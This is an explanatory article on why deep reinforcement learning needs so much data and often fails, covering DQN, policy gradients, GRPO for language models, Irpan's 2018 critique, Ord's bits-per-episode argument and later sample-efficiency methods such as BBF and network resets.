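# Why deep reinforcement learning often fails in practice

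## How deep reinforcement learning works, and the 2018 case against it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts without being shown the right action and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the algorithm adjusts a neural network, a mathematical function with anywhere from thousands to billions of tunable weights. Researchers have used the method to play video games and Go, to control robots, and more recently to train language models on mathematics and programming, but it has a reputation for being hard to get working. The best-known account of its difficulties is a February 2018 essay by Alex Irpan, then at Google Brain. Most of the problems he describes come from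 particular parts of the learning procedure.

### The learning loop

In an Atari game, for example, the agent observes the pixels on the screen at each step and picks a joystick move. The emulator advances the game and returns a new screen and a reward, which is the change in score. Every so often, a learning algorithm uses the record of play to adjust the weights of the agent's neural network slightly. The updated agent then continues playing, and the process repeats.

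The rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes is the policy, written π. It usually has some randomness in it, so π(a|s) stands for the probability of action a in state s. (Strictly, the state is the whole situation and the observation may be only part of it, but the literature tends to write s for both.) An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to end. What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from now until the end of the episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

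$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so a faster route to the same goal scores slightly better. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end, and it sets how far ahead the agent effectively plans. This is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10 when it is 0.9.

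A value function estimates the return to expect. There are two versions, one for a state and one for a state plus a first action:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a]$$

Both assume that the agent follows policy π afterwards. They obey a consistency rule called the Bellman equation. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of the free course Spinning Up, explains that the value of where you are equals the reward you expect there plus the (discounted) value of wherever you land next. This lets an algorithm learn about the distant future from single steps, without waiting for each episode to finish.

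### Learning values: DQN

If the agent knew the best return it could still achieve after each action, it could act well by picking the action with the highest value. Q-learning is a method for learning these values. For a tiny problem, they can be stored in a table with one entry per state and action. Atari has far too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network has to estimate the values and generalise between similar screens.

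From each recorded step (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) the algorithm computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

and shifts the network's weights θ so as to shrink the squared gap between y and its current estimate Q(s, a; θ). The target itself contains a value estimate. This is bootstrapping, and it marks a real difference from supervised learning, where the correct answers stand fixed before training begins. Here they move as the network changes, and early in training they are mostly wrong.

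Researchers had long known that combining reinforcement learning with neural networks could fail. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, reached superhuman play in the 1990s with a small neural network and self-play, but similar attempts in chess, Go and checkers did less well. Theorists then showed that Q-learning with nonlinear networks could diverge, with its estimates growing ever larger instead of settling. Most of the field switched to simpler linear estimators, according to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013). That paper presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned seven Atari games from raw pixels. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended it to 49 games.

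Much of DQN's stability came from a replay buffer. DQN stores the most recent million frames of play and trains on random batches of 32 steps, so it can use each step in many updates. Random sampling also breaks up runs of similar consecutive frames and averages the training data over many past versions of the policy. Without that averaging, a network that currently favours moving left trains mostly on left-hand situations. If its preference flips, so does its training data, and the policy and the data can keep shifting in response to each other. Because older policies collected most of the buffer, DQN has to learn off-policy. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that performance deteriorated severely when the team switched replay off.

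The 2015 version added a target network (θ⁻ in the formula), a frozen copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only once every fixed number of updates. An update that raises the estimate for one screen often raises the estimate for the next screen too, because the two look alike. Without the frozen copy, this would also raise the target for the first estimate, and the estimates could keep growing. The copy delays this feedback, which makes runaway growth much less likely.

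DQN also has to try actions that look worse, so with probability ε it picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimate. The team started ε at 1 and lowered it to 0.1 over the first million frames.

### Learning the policy directly

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself, looking for the change in its weights that most increases the expected return J(θ). This is hard because the return depends on an environment that the algorithm can sample but cannot differentiate.

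A piece of calculus gets round this. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which turns the gradient into an average over episodes that the agent can simply play. The logarithm of an episode's probability then splits into a sum, with one term for each choice by the policy and one for each response by the environment. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their derivatives are zero. What remains is the REINFORCE formula, which Ronald Williams published in 1992:

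$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

Here τ is an episode and R(τ) is its return. In practice, the agent plays some episodes, and training raises the probability of every action in each one in proportion to that episode's return.

The trouble is noise. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, call the credit causally coarse, because every action gets credit for the whole episode, including rewards that came before it. Dropping those earlier rewards leaves the gradient unchanged on average and makes it less noisy. So does subtracting a baseline, any number that depends on the state but not on the action. With V as the baseline, the weight on each action becomes the advantage:

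$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

For example, suppose two equally likely actions lead to returns of 100 and 101. If updates are weighted by raw return, each one greatly raises the probability of whichever action the agent sampled, and it takes many samples for the difference of 1 to have a clear effect. Subtracting the average return of 100.5 changes the weights to −0.5 and +0.5, so every sample moves the policy in the right direction.

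V is unknown, so the algorithm usually trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate it. The policy network is called the actor. The algorithm can estimate advantages from complete episodes, which gives unbiased but noisy estimates, or bootstrap from the critic after a single step, which reduces the noise but introduces the critic's errors. Many implementations combine the two.

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the Spinning Up course, warns that the "loss" a policy gradient program minimises does not measure performance, which surprises people who come from supervised learning. Its gradient is correct only for data that the current policy has just collected, so after one update the same data no longer gives the correct gradient. The loss can go down while the average return collapses.

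Two algorithms built on these ideas appear throughout the research on failures. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a policy gradient method that limits how far each round of updates can move the policy away from the one that collected the data. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an off-policy actor-critic method that maximises policy entropy as well as reward, which favours policies that spread their choices across actions.

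### The test beds

Atari games became the standard benchmark partly because the score is a ready-made reward. Scores differ wildly in scale from game to game, so researchers convert them into human-normalised scores:

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

Random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. The tester, a professional, practiced each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes each, with the sound off. A score of 100% is therefore respectable but far below the best human play. The 2015 work set the threshold for "human-level" at only 75%, and DQN passed it on 29 of the 49 games. It used a separate network for each game, with the same architecture and settings throughout.

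The other common test bed is MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls a simulated body. The agent usually observes the position and velocity of each joint and chooses how hard to drive it. In HalfCheetah, for example, the body has two legs and can move only within a vertical plane, and the reward is its forward speed. The "max" in the DQN target is awkward to compute here because actions are continuous, so the agent can't compare every possible force the way it can compare 18 joystick moves. Work on MuJoCo therefore tends to use methods with an explicit policy, such as PPO and SAC.

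### The same loop with a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so it is already a policy. The observation is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the episode is the finished answer. A program then checks the answer, using an answer key for a maths problem or unit tests for code, and returns a checkable reward, often just 1 or 0. Earlier training of this kind mostly relied instead on a second model trained to predict human preferences.

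A popular algorithm for this setting is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question it samples a group of G answers and compares them with one another:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the basic form, every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether it was part of the decisive step or a digression. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round.

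The group average replaces the critic. Shen and colleagues cite the memory this saves as a main advantage, since a critic for a large language model is another large network. The update is still a policy gradient. *KDRL*, a 2025 paper on training reasoning models, starts from the REINFORCE objective and adds the advantage and a limit on the size of updates. The biggest difference from Atari is the starting point. DQN begins with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned from a vast body of text, so some of its first attempts may well be correct.

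### Irpan's argument

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), written before the language-model work existed in its present form, makes five complaints. Training needs an enormous amount of experience, even for tasks that people pick up in minutes. It is hard to write a reward function that produces the behaviour its designer wanted and that an agent can learn from. Even with a good reward, training often gets stuck on poor behaviour. A policy that does succeed may have overfitted to the quirks of one environment. Finally, among runs that differ only in their random seed, some can succeed while others fail completely.

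Irpan offers a rough theory for the last of these, based on the loop. The agent's own policy collects its data, and the only supervision is a single number. A policy that happens to find something good early gathers better data and improves faster, while one that doesn't becomes more confident that any deviation will fail. The problems also compound each other. A million steps may sound manageable, but a researcher has to repeat them for several seeds at every setting worth testing.

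In a widely remembered Facebook remark, Irpan said that whenever someone asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time. That figure is a practitioner's estimate and isn't based on a count. Irpan acknowledges that he usually cites papers, mostly from Berkeley, Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI, for their negative examples and leaves out the positive ones. He also acknowledges that several of his stories about reward functions are second-hand. His examples are good evidence that capable teams ran into these failures, sometimes on very simple tasks, but they can't establish how often the failures happen.

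His claim is narrower than the essay's title might suggest. He criticises the empirical behaviour of deep reinforcement learning, not reinforcement learning in general, and he isn't confident that the criticisms apply to small problems solved with tables or linear estimators. He also worked in the field and expected it to succeed. He lists several possible solutions, including faster hardware, learned models of the environment, learned reward functions, and using reinforcement learning to fine-tune a network that has already learned by other means, as developers of language models now do. He wrote that he would keep telling people no, but would add that they should "ask me again in a few years".

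Two years later, Tessler, at the Technion in Israel, replied with *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works – Now What?* He argues that new algorithms had dealt with most of Irpan's problems, and points to more sample-efficient methods, learning from human preferences and agents that cope with unfamiliar conditions. Tessler's standard for "works" is that agents find good solutions consistently, whereas earlier some seeds succeeded and many failed. He relies on massively parallel training to meet that standard, which would be of little help to someone with a physical robot and no simulator. He also shows a standard algorithm going from complete failure to near the best known results on a simulated humanoid after "a little hyper-parameter tuning". This supports the claim that the methods could work, but leaves open whether a newcomer could get them to.

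Mannor was less optimistic in *Why does reinforcement learning not work (for you)?*, on the same Technion site. He describes a pessimist camp which holds that reinforcement learning works only with huge amounts of data, and essentially only on problems where one can overfit the test set. He saw no indication that the pessimists were wrong. He blamed the algorithms less than the researchers who had worked on scaling up and neglected most of what an engineer needs from a deployed system.

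## Why learning from reward takes so much data

Of Irpan's five complaints, the need for huge amounts of experience is the easiest to measure. The strongest Atari agent at the time was Rainbow, which adds six later improvements to DQN. In *Rainbow* (2017), Hessel, Modayil and colleagues trained a separate copy of the agent on each of 57 games and tracked the median human-normalised score. Irpan read from their chart that the median passed 100% after about 18 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is 83 hours of play for each game. Distributional DQN, the previous record holder, needed about 70 million frames, or 324 hours. The original DQN never reached 100% in 200 million frames, which is more than five weeks of play, and Hessel and colleagues list its final median as 79%.

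Irpan contrasts these figures with the few minutes that most people need to pick up an Atari game. The professional tester's two hours of practice on each game may be a fairer comparison, and Rainbow needed roughly 40 times as much. The figures were already falling, though. Rainbow matched DQN's final score after only 7 million frames, which took less than ten hours on a single graphics processor, and later methods need much less data still.

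Deep reinforcement learning needs a lot of data even when the agent doesn't have to learn to see. The MuJoCo tasks usually involve no images, yet Irpan says they take between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn, depending on the task. A 2017 DeepMind project that taught simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles used 64 workers for more than 100 hours. Irpan counts this as 6,400 CPU hours, assuming each worker is one processor. These requirements matter little where experience is easy to collect, as it is in games, but Irpan worries that it is hard to collect in most real-world settings.

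### Late rewards and noisy gradients

One cause is the delay between actions and rewards. The action that earned points in a game may have happened long before the points arrived, and the algorithm has to work out which action it was. This is the credit assignment problem. In DQN, the effect of a reward spreads backwards through the value estimates. The first time the agent scores, training raises the estimate for the last action before the points. The estimate for the action before that rises only when its own target includes the raised estimate, and so on back through the episode. The frozen target network slows this down further, because targets don't include a raised estimate until the network's next refresh.

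Rainbow refreshes the frozen copy every 32,000 frames. Its multi-step targets add the actual rewards from three steps to an estimate of later rewards, so the effect of a reward can spread back three decisions per refresh. To reach an action taken 30 decisions before the points, the effect needs about nine refreshes, or 80 minutes of play (288,000 frames). Those 30 decisions span only two seconds, because the agent holds each action for four frames. With one-step targets, the effect would need more than four hours of play to reach the same action. In practice it can spread faster, since the network gives similar estimates to similar screens, but multi-step targets still clearly help. When Hessel and colleagues removed Rainbow's six improvements one at a time, the median score fell most when they removed either multi-step targets or prioritised replay, which revisits surprising steps more often.

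A policy gradient method can avoid this slow spread by using the return of the whole episode, but this makes its updates noisy. Suppose an episode has 100 decisions and only one of them affects the outcome. The update makes all 100 more likely or all 100 less likely, and the effects on the 99 irrelevant decisions cancel out only on average, over many episodes. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) see this as the root cause of poor results when developers train language models on tasks with dozens or hundreds of intermediate decisions. In these tasks, the model usually learns only at the end whether it succeeded.

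Averaging out the noise is slow because the error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Suppose one action leads to success 50% of the time and another 51%. To distinguish that difference from chance by two standard errors, the agent has to try each action about 20,000 times. A policy gradient method starts updating the policy before the difference is that clear, but with much less data, the net change in the policy depends more on chance than on the difference between the actions.

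Many methods also throw their data away. Because policy gradients need fresh data, REINFORCE uses each episode for one update, and PPO makes a few passes over a batch before it collects a new one. DQN and Rainbow reuse data more, training on 32 stored steps for every four new steps, so each step is used in about eight updates on average. Rainbow still needed 18 million frames, so discarded data can be only part of the explanation.

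### Before the first success

Suppose an agent must open a combination lock by making 20 binary choices, and receives a reward of 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. Random play opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Until the first success, every return is zero. REINFORCE multiplies each term in its gradient formula by the return, so the gradient is also zero and the agent keeps choosing at random.

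The search continues after the first success. Suppose the resulting update raises the probability of each correct choice from 50% to 55%. The chance of opening the lock goes up nearly sevenfold, but only to about 1 in 156,000. Each success comes sooner than the last, so a plot of the average reward would stay flat for a very long time and then shoot up.

Each extra choice doubles the average wait for the first success. Feedback along the way would greatly shorten the wait. If the episode ended at the first wrong choice, an agent that remembered its mistakes would need only about 11 episodes, because it would guess wrong ten times on average before succeeding.

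The best-known real case is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must take many actions before collecting the first reward. Hessel and colleagues cite it as a clear example of the limits of DQN's occasional random actions.

A language model has usually learned enough from text to succeed now and then, but GRPO has its own version of the problem, since it learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. For a group of eight answers and a success rate of p, the chance of this is

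$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

When the model solves a problem half the time, fewer than 1% of groups are wasted. The share rises to 43% at a success rate of 10%, and to 92% at 1%. Problems that the model solves 99% of the time waste the same share of groups as those it solves 1% of the time.

### Bits per episode

Information theory measures how much an outcome can teach. If the agent succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail reward carries on average

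$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 bits at 1%. A failure that everyone expected is hardly news. For the combination lock, the figure is about 0.00002 bits per episode. Writing down the combination takes 20 bits, which fits with a search of about a million episodes.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to language models in his essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from their context, so he estimates that each one supplies only about 3 bits for most of pretraining. As a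 rough check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters, by some ten trillion tokens of training text, and again gets about 3 bits per token.

In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass or fail, which carries at most 1 bit of information. Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and a version from May 2025 used about 23,000. The model therefore receives less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 generated tokens, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agent tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that an episode uses at least a million output tokens, so the model would receive less than 1 bit per million.

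Ord concedes that this argument could carry "a lot less weight" than it first appears to. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less in either kind of training. A reward with partial credit could carry more than 1 bit, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of pretraining goes into learning details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

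*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward provides only a small signal but separates it cleanly from the noise. If a model samples k answers to a question, a pass/fail reward supplies at most k bits, and the rest of the text is noise. Over many fresh answers, the features that lead to success correlate with the reward and add up, while the irrelevant ones cancel out. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead copies a worked solution written by someone else. Nothing marks which parts of the solution matter, so the model has to absorb the wording and layout along with the reasoning.

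If each reward carries little information, reinforcement learning should need much less room than supervised fine-tuning to store what it learns. To test this, Morris and colleagues froze the 7.6 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 new numbers, which adjust the model's layers in fixed random directions. They tested the model on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Training the 13 numbers with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. The smaller GRPO run used about 90,000 rewards (7,500 problems, four answers each, three passes), and the 13 numbers it trained take up 208 bits.

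The result is striking, but the GSM8K gain may overstate the method's benefit. In another comparison in the paper, which uses a different training set-up, training 13 numbers raises the same model's GSM8K score only from 88.2% to 91.8%. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters were trained. Morris and colleagues also mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

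Still, a gain of ten points from 208 bits is hard to explain unless the model already had most of the ability and needed only a small change to use it. This is compatible with Ord's estimate. A few clean bits can improve performance a lot when they select among things a model can already do, but they can't teach it much that is new. Ord similarly guesses that reinforcement learning gives great depth on the tasks that developers train for, and that its low information content will appear as a lack of breadth elsewhere. He doesn't test this hypothesis.

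### Training longer or thinking longer

In a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the results of two ways to spend more compute on a reasoning model: more reinforcement learning before release, or more inference, meaning letting the finished model think longer about each question. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. o1's score on AIME rose from roughly 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more training.

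Both sets of points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and the line for training is half as steep as the line for inference. At these slopes, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. A later chart for o3, the successor to o1, fits this pattern, with a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raising the score from about 26% to 88%. Ord thinks the early gains took little extra compute only because reinforcement learning began at about 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

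He also estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain because it combines his ratio with separate estimates of how inference trades off against pretraining, and extrapolates both across many powers of ten. Oxford's repository lists the essay as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

Low information per episode can explain reinforcement learning's poor scaling only if the information per unit of compute also falls as training goes on. Ord's essay connects the two, but a reply from a commenter he addresses as Jacob identifies a gap in that reasoning. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times more compute at every stage, the whole curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart but keep the same slope.

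Growing answers could do this. According to Ord, the answers of DeepSeek-R1 grew steadily during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps N, the total compute grows with N², so 100 times more compute pays for only 10 times more steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of N, then

$$\text{score} \propto \log N = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(\text{compute})$$

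and the slope halves. Ord agreed that growing episodes are probably part of the story, while warning that this calculation rests on some large assumptions. Jacob suspects that the true disadvantage is real but smaller than Ord estimated, and that better training data would reduce it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It says the data on reinforcement learning is limited, because the slopes were estimated from a few points on charts without numbers on their axes. The complaint about axes is only partly fair, because Ord also found a version of the o1 chart that shows relative compute. The small number of points is a bigger problem, especially as nearly all of them come from one company.

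Epoch AI's other objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one scaling study, an improved training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Ord's gap is a factor of two in slope, so an improvement that large would close it, although the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. Epoch AI also thinks developers have probably made training more efficient since those models, and advises taking the 10,000-fold figure "with a grain of salt".

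Epoch AI and Ord both think that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from letting models make good use of longer chains of reasoning. Epoch AI adds that training also lets models solve some tasks that no amount of extra reasoning would have solved before. More inference can't replace training on those tasks, so Ord's ratio can apply only to tasks where either one would work.

### How much people bring to a new game

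One weakness of the comparison with human players is that people start with knowledge of the world. Someone who sees a ladder on the screen already knows what it is for. Irpan similarly argues that because a standard algorithm is general and assumes so little about its task, it uses huge numbers of samples to learn things that a programmer could have written in by hand.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a new game. They used a small platform game that gives no feedback until the player finishes it. Forty people finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 action inputs. Another forty played the same game with new textures that hid what the objects were, and averaged two minutes and about 6,500 inputs. An agent with a curiosity bonus, which rewards it for reaching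 situations it can't yet predict, took about 4 million inputs on either version.

The main experiment used a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy. The researchers made different versions by disguising parts of the picture or changing how the controls worked, but kept the layout, the reward and the shortest route the same. A separate group of 120 people, recruited online, played each version.

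| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (enemies look like coins) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with the disguised background, but no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Dummy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
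| All visual cues masked | 20 | 40 |

General knowledge helped people more than specific knowledge. Knowing that distinct objects are worth visiting, and that things which look alike behave alike, helped more than knowing that keys open doors. When every visual cue was masked, people wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay. The people who quit don't count towards the average, so the true slowdown is probably larger than the elevenfold difference in the table.

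Dubey and colleagues also checked that the disguised games weren't simply harder to see. They ran the curiosity-driven agent on disguised versions of the small game, because agents at the time couldn't solve the larger one. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the uses of platforms did not significantly affect the agent. Making similar things look different nearly doubled its training time. They attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way and so has a built-in bias toward visual similarity. The averages cover only five successful runs, so they may understate how much training the agent typically needs. A3C, a standard actor-critic method without the curiosity bonus, didn't come close to finishing after 10 million steps.

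Prior knowledge explains much of the human advantage, but probably not all of it. On the small game, the agent needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people did, so an elevenfold slowdown would still leave people more than 100 times ahead. But this estimate applies a result from one game to another, and players in the fully masked version still had a lot of useful knowledge, including that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left, and that games have goals. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, even they struggled to finish the game, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

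The same knowledge can also make people score worse. Dubey and colleagues built another game, with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in empty space. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

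## Ways to learn from less data

Since Irpan's essay, researchers have greatly reduced how much play Atari agents need. They usually measure this on the Atari 100k benchmark, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced with an agent called SimPLe. An agent gets 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. At four frames per step, this is 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, about as long as the human tester had to practice. The benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory, as Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) note in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*.

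SimPLe learned to predict how a game would continue and trained its policy in these simulated games. Its scores were low. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports that SimPLe reached 617 points on Alien. Random play scores 228 and the human tester 7,128, so SimPLe's human-normalised score is about 6%.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) compared several later agents with its own, BBF. Its main measure is the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of all runs and averages the rest, so that a few easy games don't dominate the result.

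| Agent | Main idea | Interquartile mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER (2019) | Rainbow with new settings | 18.3% | 18.9% |
| DrQ(ε) (2021) | Randomly shifted images, new settings | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| SPR (2021) | Also predicts its own representation of future frames | 33.7% | 39.6% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Plans by searching in a learned model | 102.0% | 111.6% |
| IRIS (2023) | Trains inside a learned model | 50.1% | 28.9% |
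| SR-SPR (2023) | SPR with more updates and periodic resets | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| BBF (2023) | SR-SPR with a larger network and other changes | 104.5% | 91.7% |

Rainbow needed 18 million frames to pass a median of 100%, and EfficientZero needed 45 times fewer. Part of the gain comes from the choice of games. Rainbow's median covers 57 games, while EfficientZero's covers only those in Atari 100k, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that the games missing from Atari 100k are much harder.

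An agent can also average 100% while playing some games much worse than the tester. BBF beat the tester on 12 of the 26 games. On Breakout its normalised score was nearly 13 times the tester's, but on Alien it was only 14%, and on Private Eye BBF scored 40 points against the tester's 69,571. Agent57, the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games, needed nearly 80 billion frames. In *Human-Level Atari 200x Faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues cut this by a factor of 200 to about 400 million frames, which is still a thousand times the Atari 100k budget.

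Scores on the benchmark have moved less since 2023. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still lists EfficientZero V2, a 2024 successor to EfficientZero, as the record holder. TWISTER, the agent in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, reached a mean of 162% and a median of 77%. This was a record for agents that learn a model but don't search ahead in it, though BBF's mean was already 225%. The new agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) has a mean of 93%, compared with 125% for the older DreamerV3. Some newer work has a different goal. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) describes a single model for all the games that scores 110%, close to the 114% of the earlier method STORM.

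### More updates from each step

An agent can learn from less experience by training on it more often. BBF makes 8 updates per step of experience, a figure called the replay ratio, compared with 0.25 for DQN. Each update uses a batch of 32 steps, so BBF trains on each step about 256 times on average, compared with 8 for DQN.

For a long time, raising the replay ratio this far made agents worse. Any network can overfit if it trains too long on a small dataset, but bootstrapping makes the problem more serious. The target in Q-learning uses the highest of several estimates, so it tends to pick an action that the network overrates, and training then spreads the error to earlier states. Normally the agent soon tries the overrated action, earns less than predicted, and corrects the estimate. With many updates between steps, the errors can build up before that happens.

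Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training too much on early experience can do lasting damage. They trained SAC to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one version, the agent collected only 100 steps of experience, trained on them 100,000 times, and then continued as normal. It had still not recovered after collecting and training on almost a million new steps. The researchers call this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience, which harms later learning.

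No one would choose such an extreme setting in practice, but a milder experiment also led to failure. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. The researchers then gave all the experience it had collected to a new agent with the same settings but freshly initialised networks. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its own networks could no longer learn from it.

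This suggests a simple remedy of periodically reinitialising some or all of the network while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops after each reset but often recovers within a few thousand steps, because the agent can immediately retrain on everything it has collected. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer, performance suffered badly.

They reset only the last layer of SPR, every 20,000 steps, and its interquartile mean on Atari 100k rose from 38% to 48%. Both figures are for the best settings they tried, so they are higher than SPR's score in the table. For SAC, which has much smaller networks, they reset everything every 200,000 steps, and its score on a set of simulated robot tasks rose from 501 to 656. The uncertainty ranges overlap for SAC but not for SPR. Resets didn't help much on tasks where the agent already succeeded consistently, such as making a simulated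 cheetah run.

D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took this further with SR-SPR, which fully resets the later layers and moves the earlier, image-processing layers 20% of the way towards random values. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, this let them raise the replay ratio to 16 without any loss of performance. BBF moves the image-processing layers 50% of the way, every 40,000 updates. After each reset, its multi-step targets initially include ten actual rewards, so that the new layers learn quickly. Over the next 10,000 updates, the number falls to three, which makes the final estimates more accurate. Meanwhile, the discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997, so the agent plans about 333 steps ahead instead of about 33.

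Resets might help not only by reducing overfitting to early data but also by restoring plasticity, a network's ability to learn new things. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare and colleagues trained ordinary networks on long sequences of supervised tasks, such as telling pairs of image classes apart. The networks gradually became worse at learning each new task, until they did no better than a shallow network. Reinforcement learning may be especially prone to this loss of plasticity, because its targets and data keep changing even when the task stays the same. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks plastic by continually reinitialising a small fraction of the least-used units, a gentler form of reset.

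Resets themselves take almost no computation, but the extra updates they permit require more. Resets are also practical only when the agent can keep its old experience and a temporary drop in performance does no harm. Such a drop is harmless in a game, but a physical robot that loses its ability to walk after each reset could break something.

### Larger networks that stay stable

In most of machine learning, larger networks perform better, but in reinforcement learning they have often performed worse. SR-SPR's performance collapsed when Schwarzer and colleagues widened its network. BBF replaces DQN's three convolutional layers with a 15-layer network, with each layer four times wider than in the original 15-layer design. BBF benefits from the extra size because of several changes that limit overfitting, including the stronger resets and weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards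 zero.

BBF also keeps SPR's additional task of predicting its own representation of future frames. This gives the network a learning signal at every step, even when the agent hasn't scored, so it doesn't depend entirely on the reward, which carries little information. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the prediction task.

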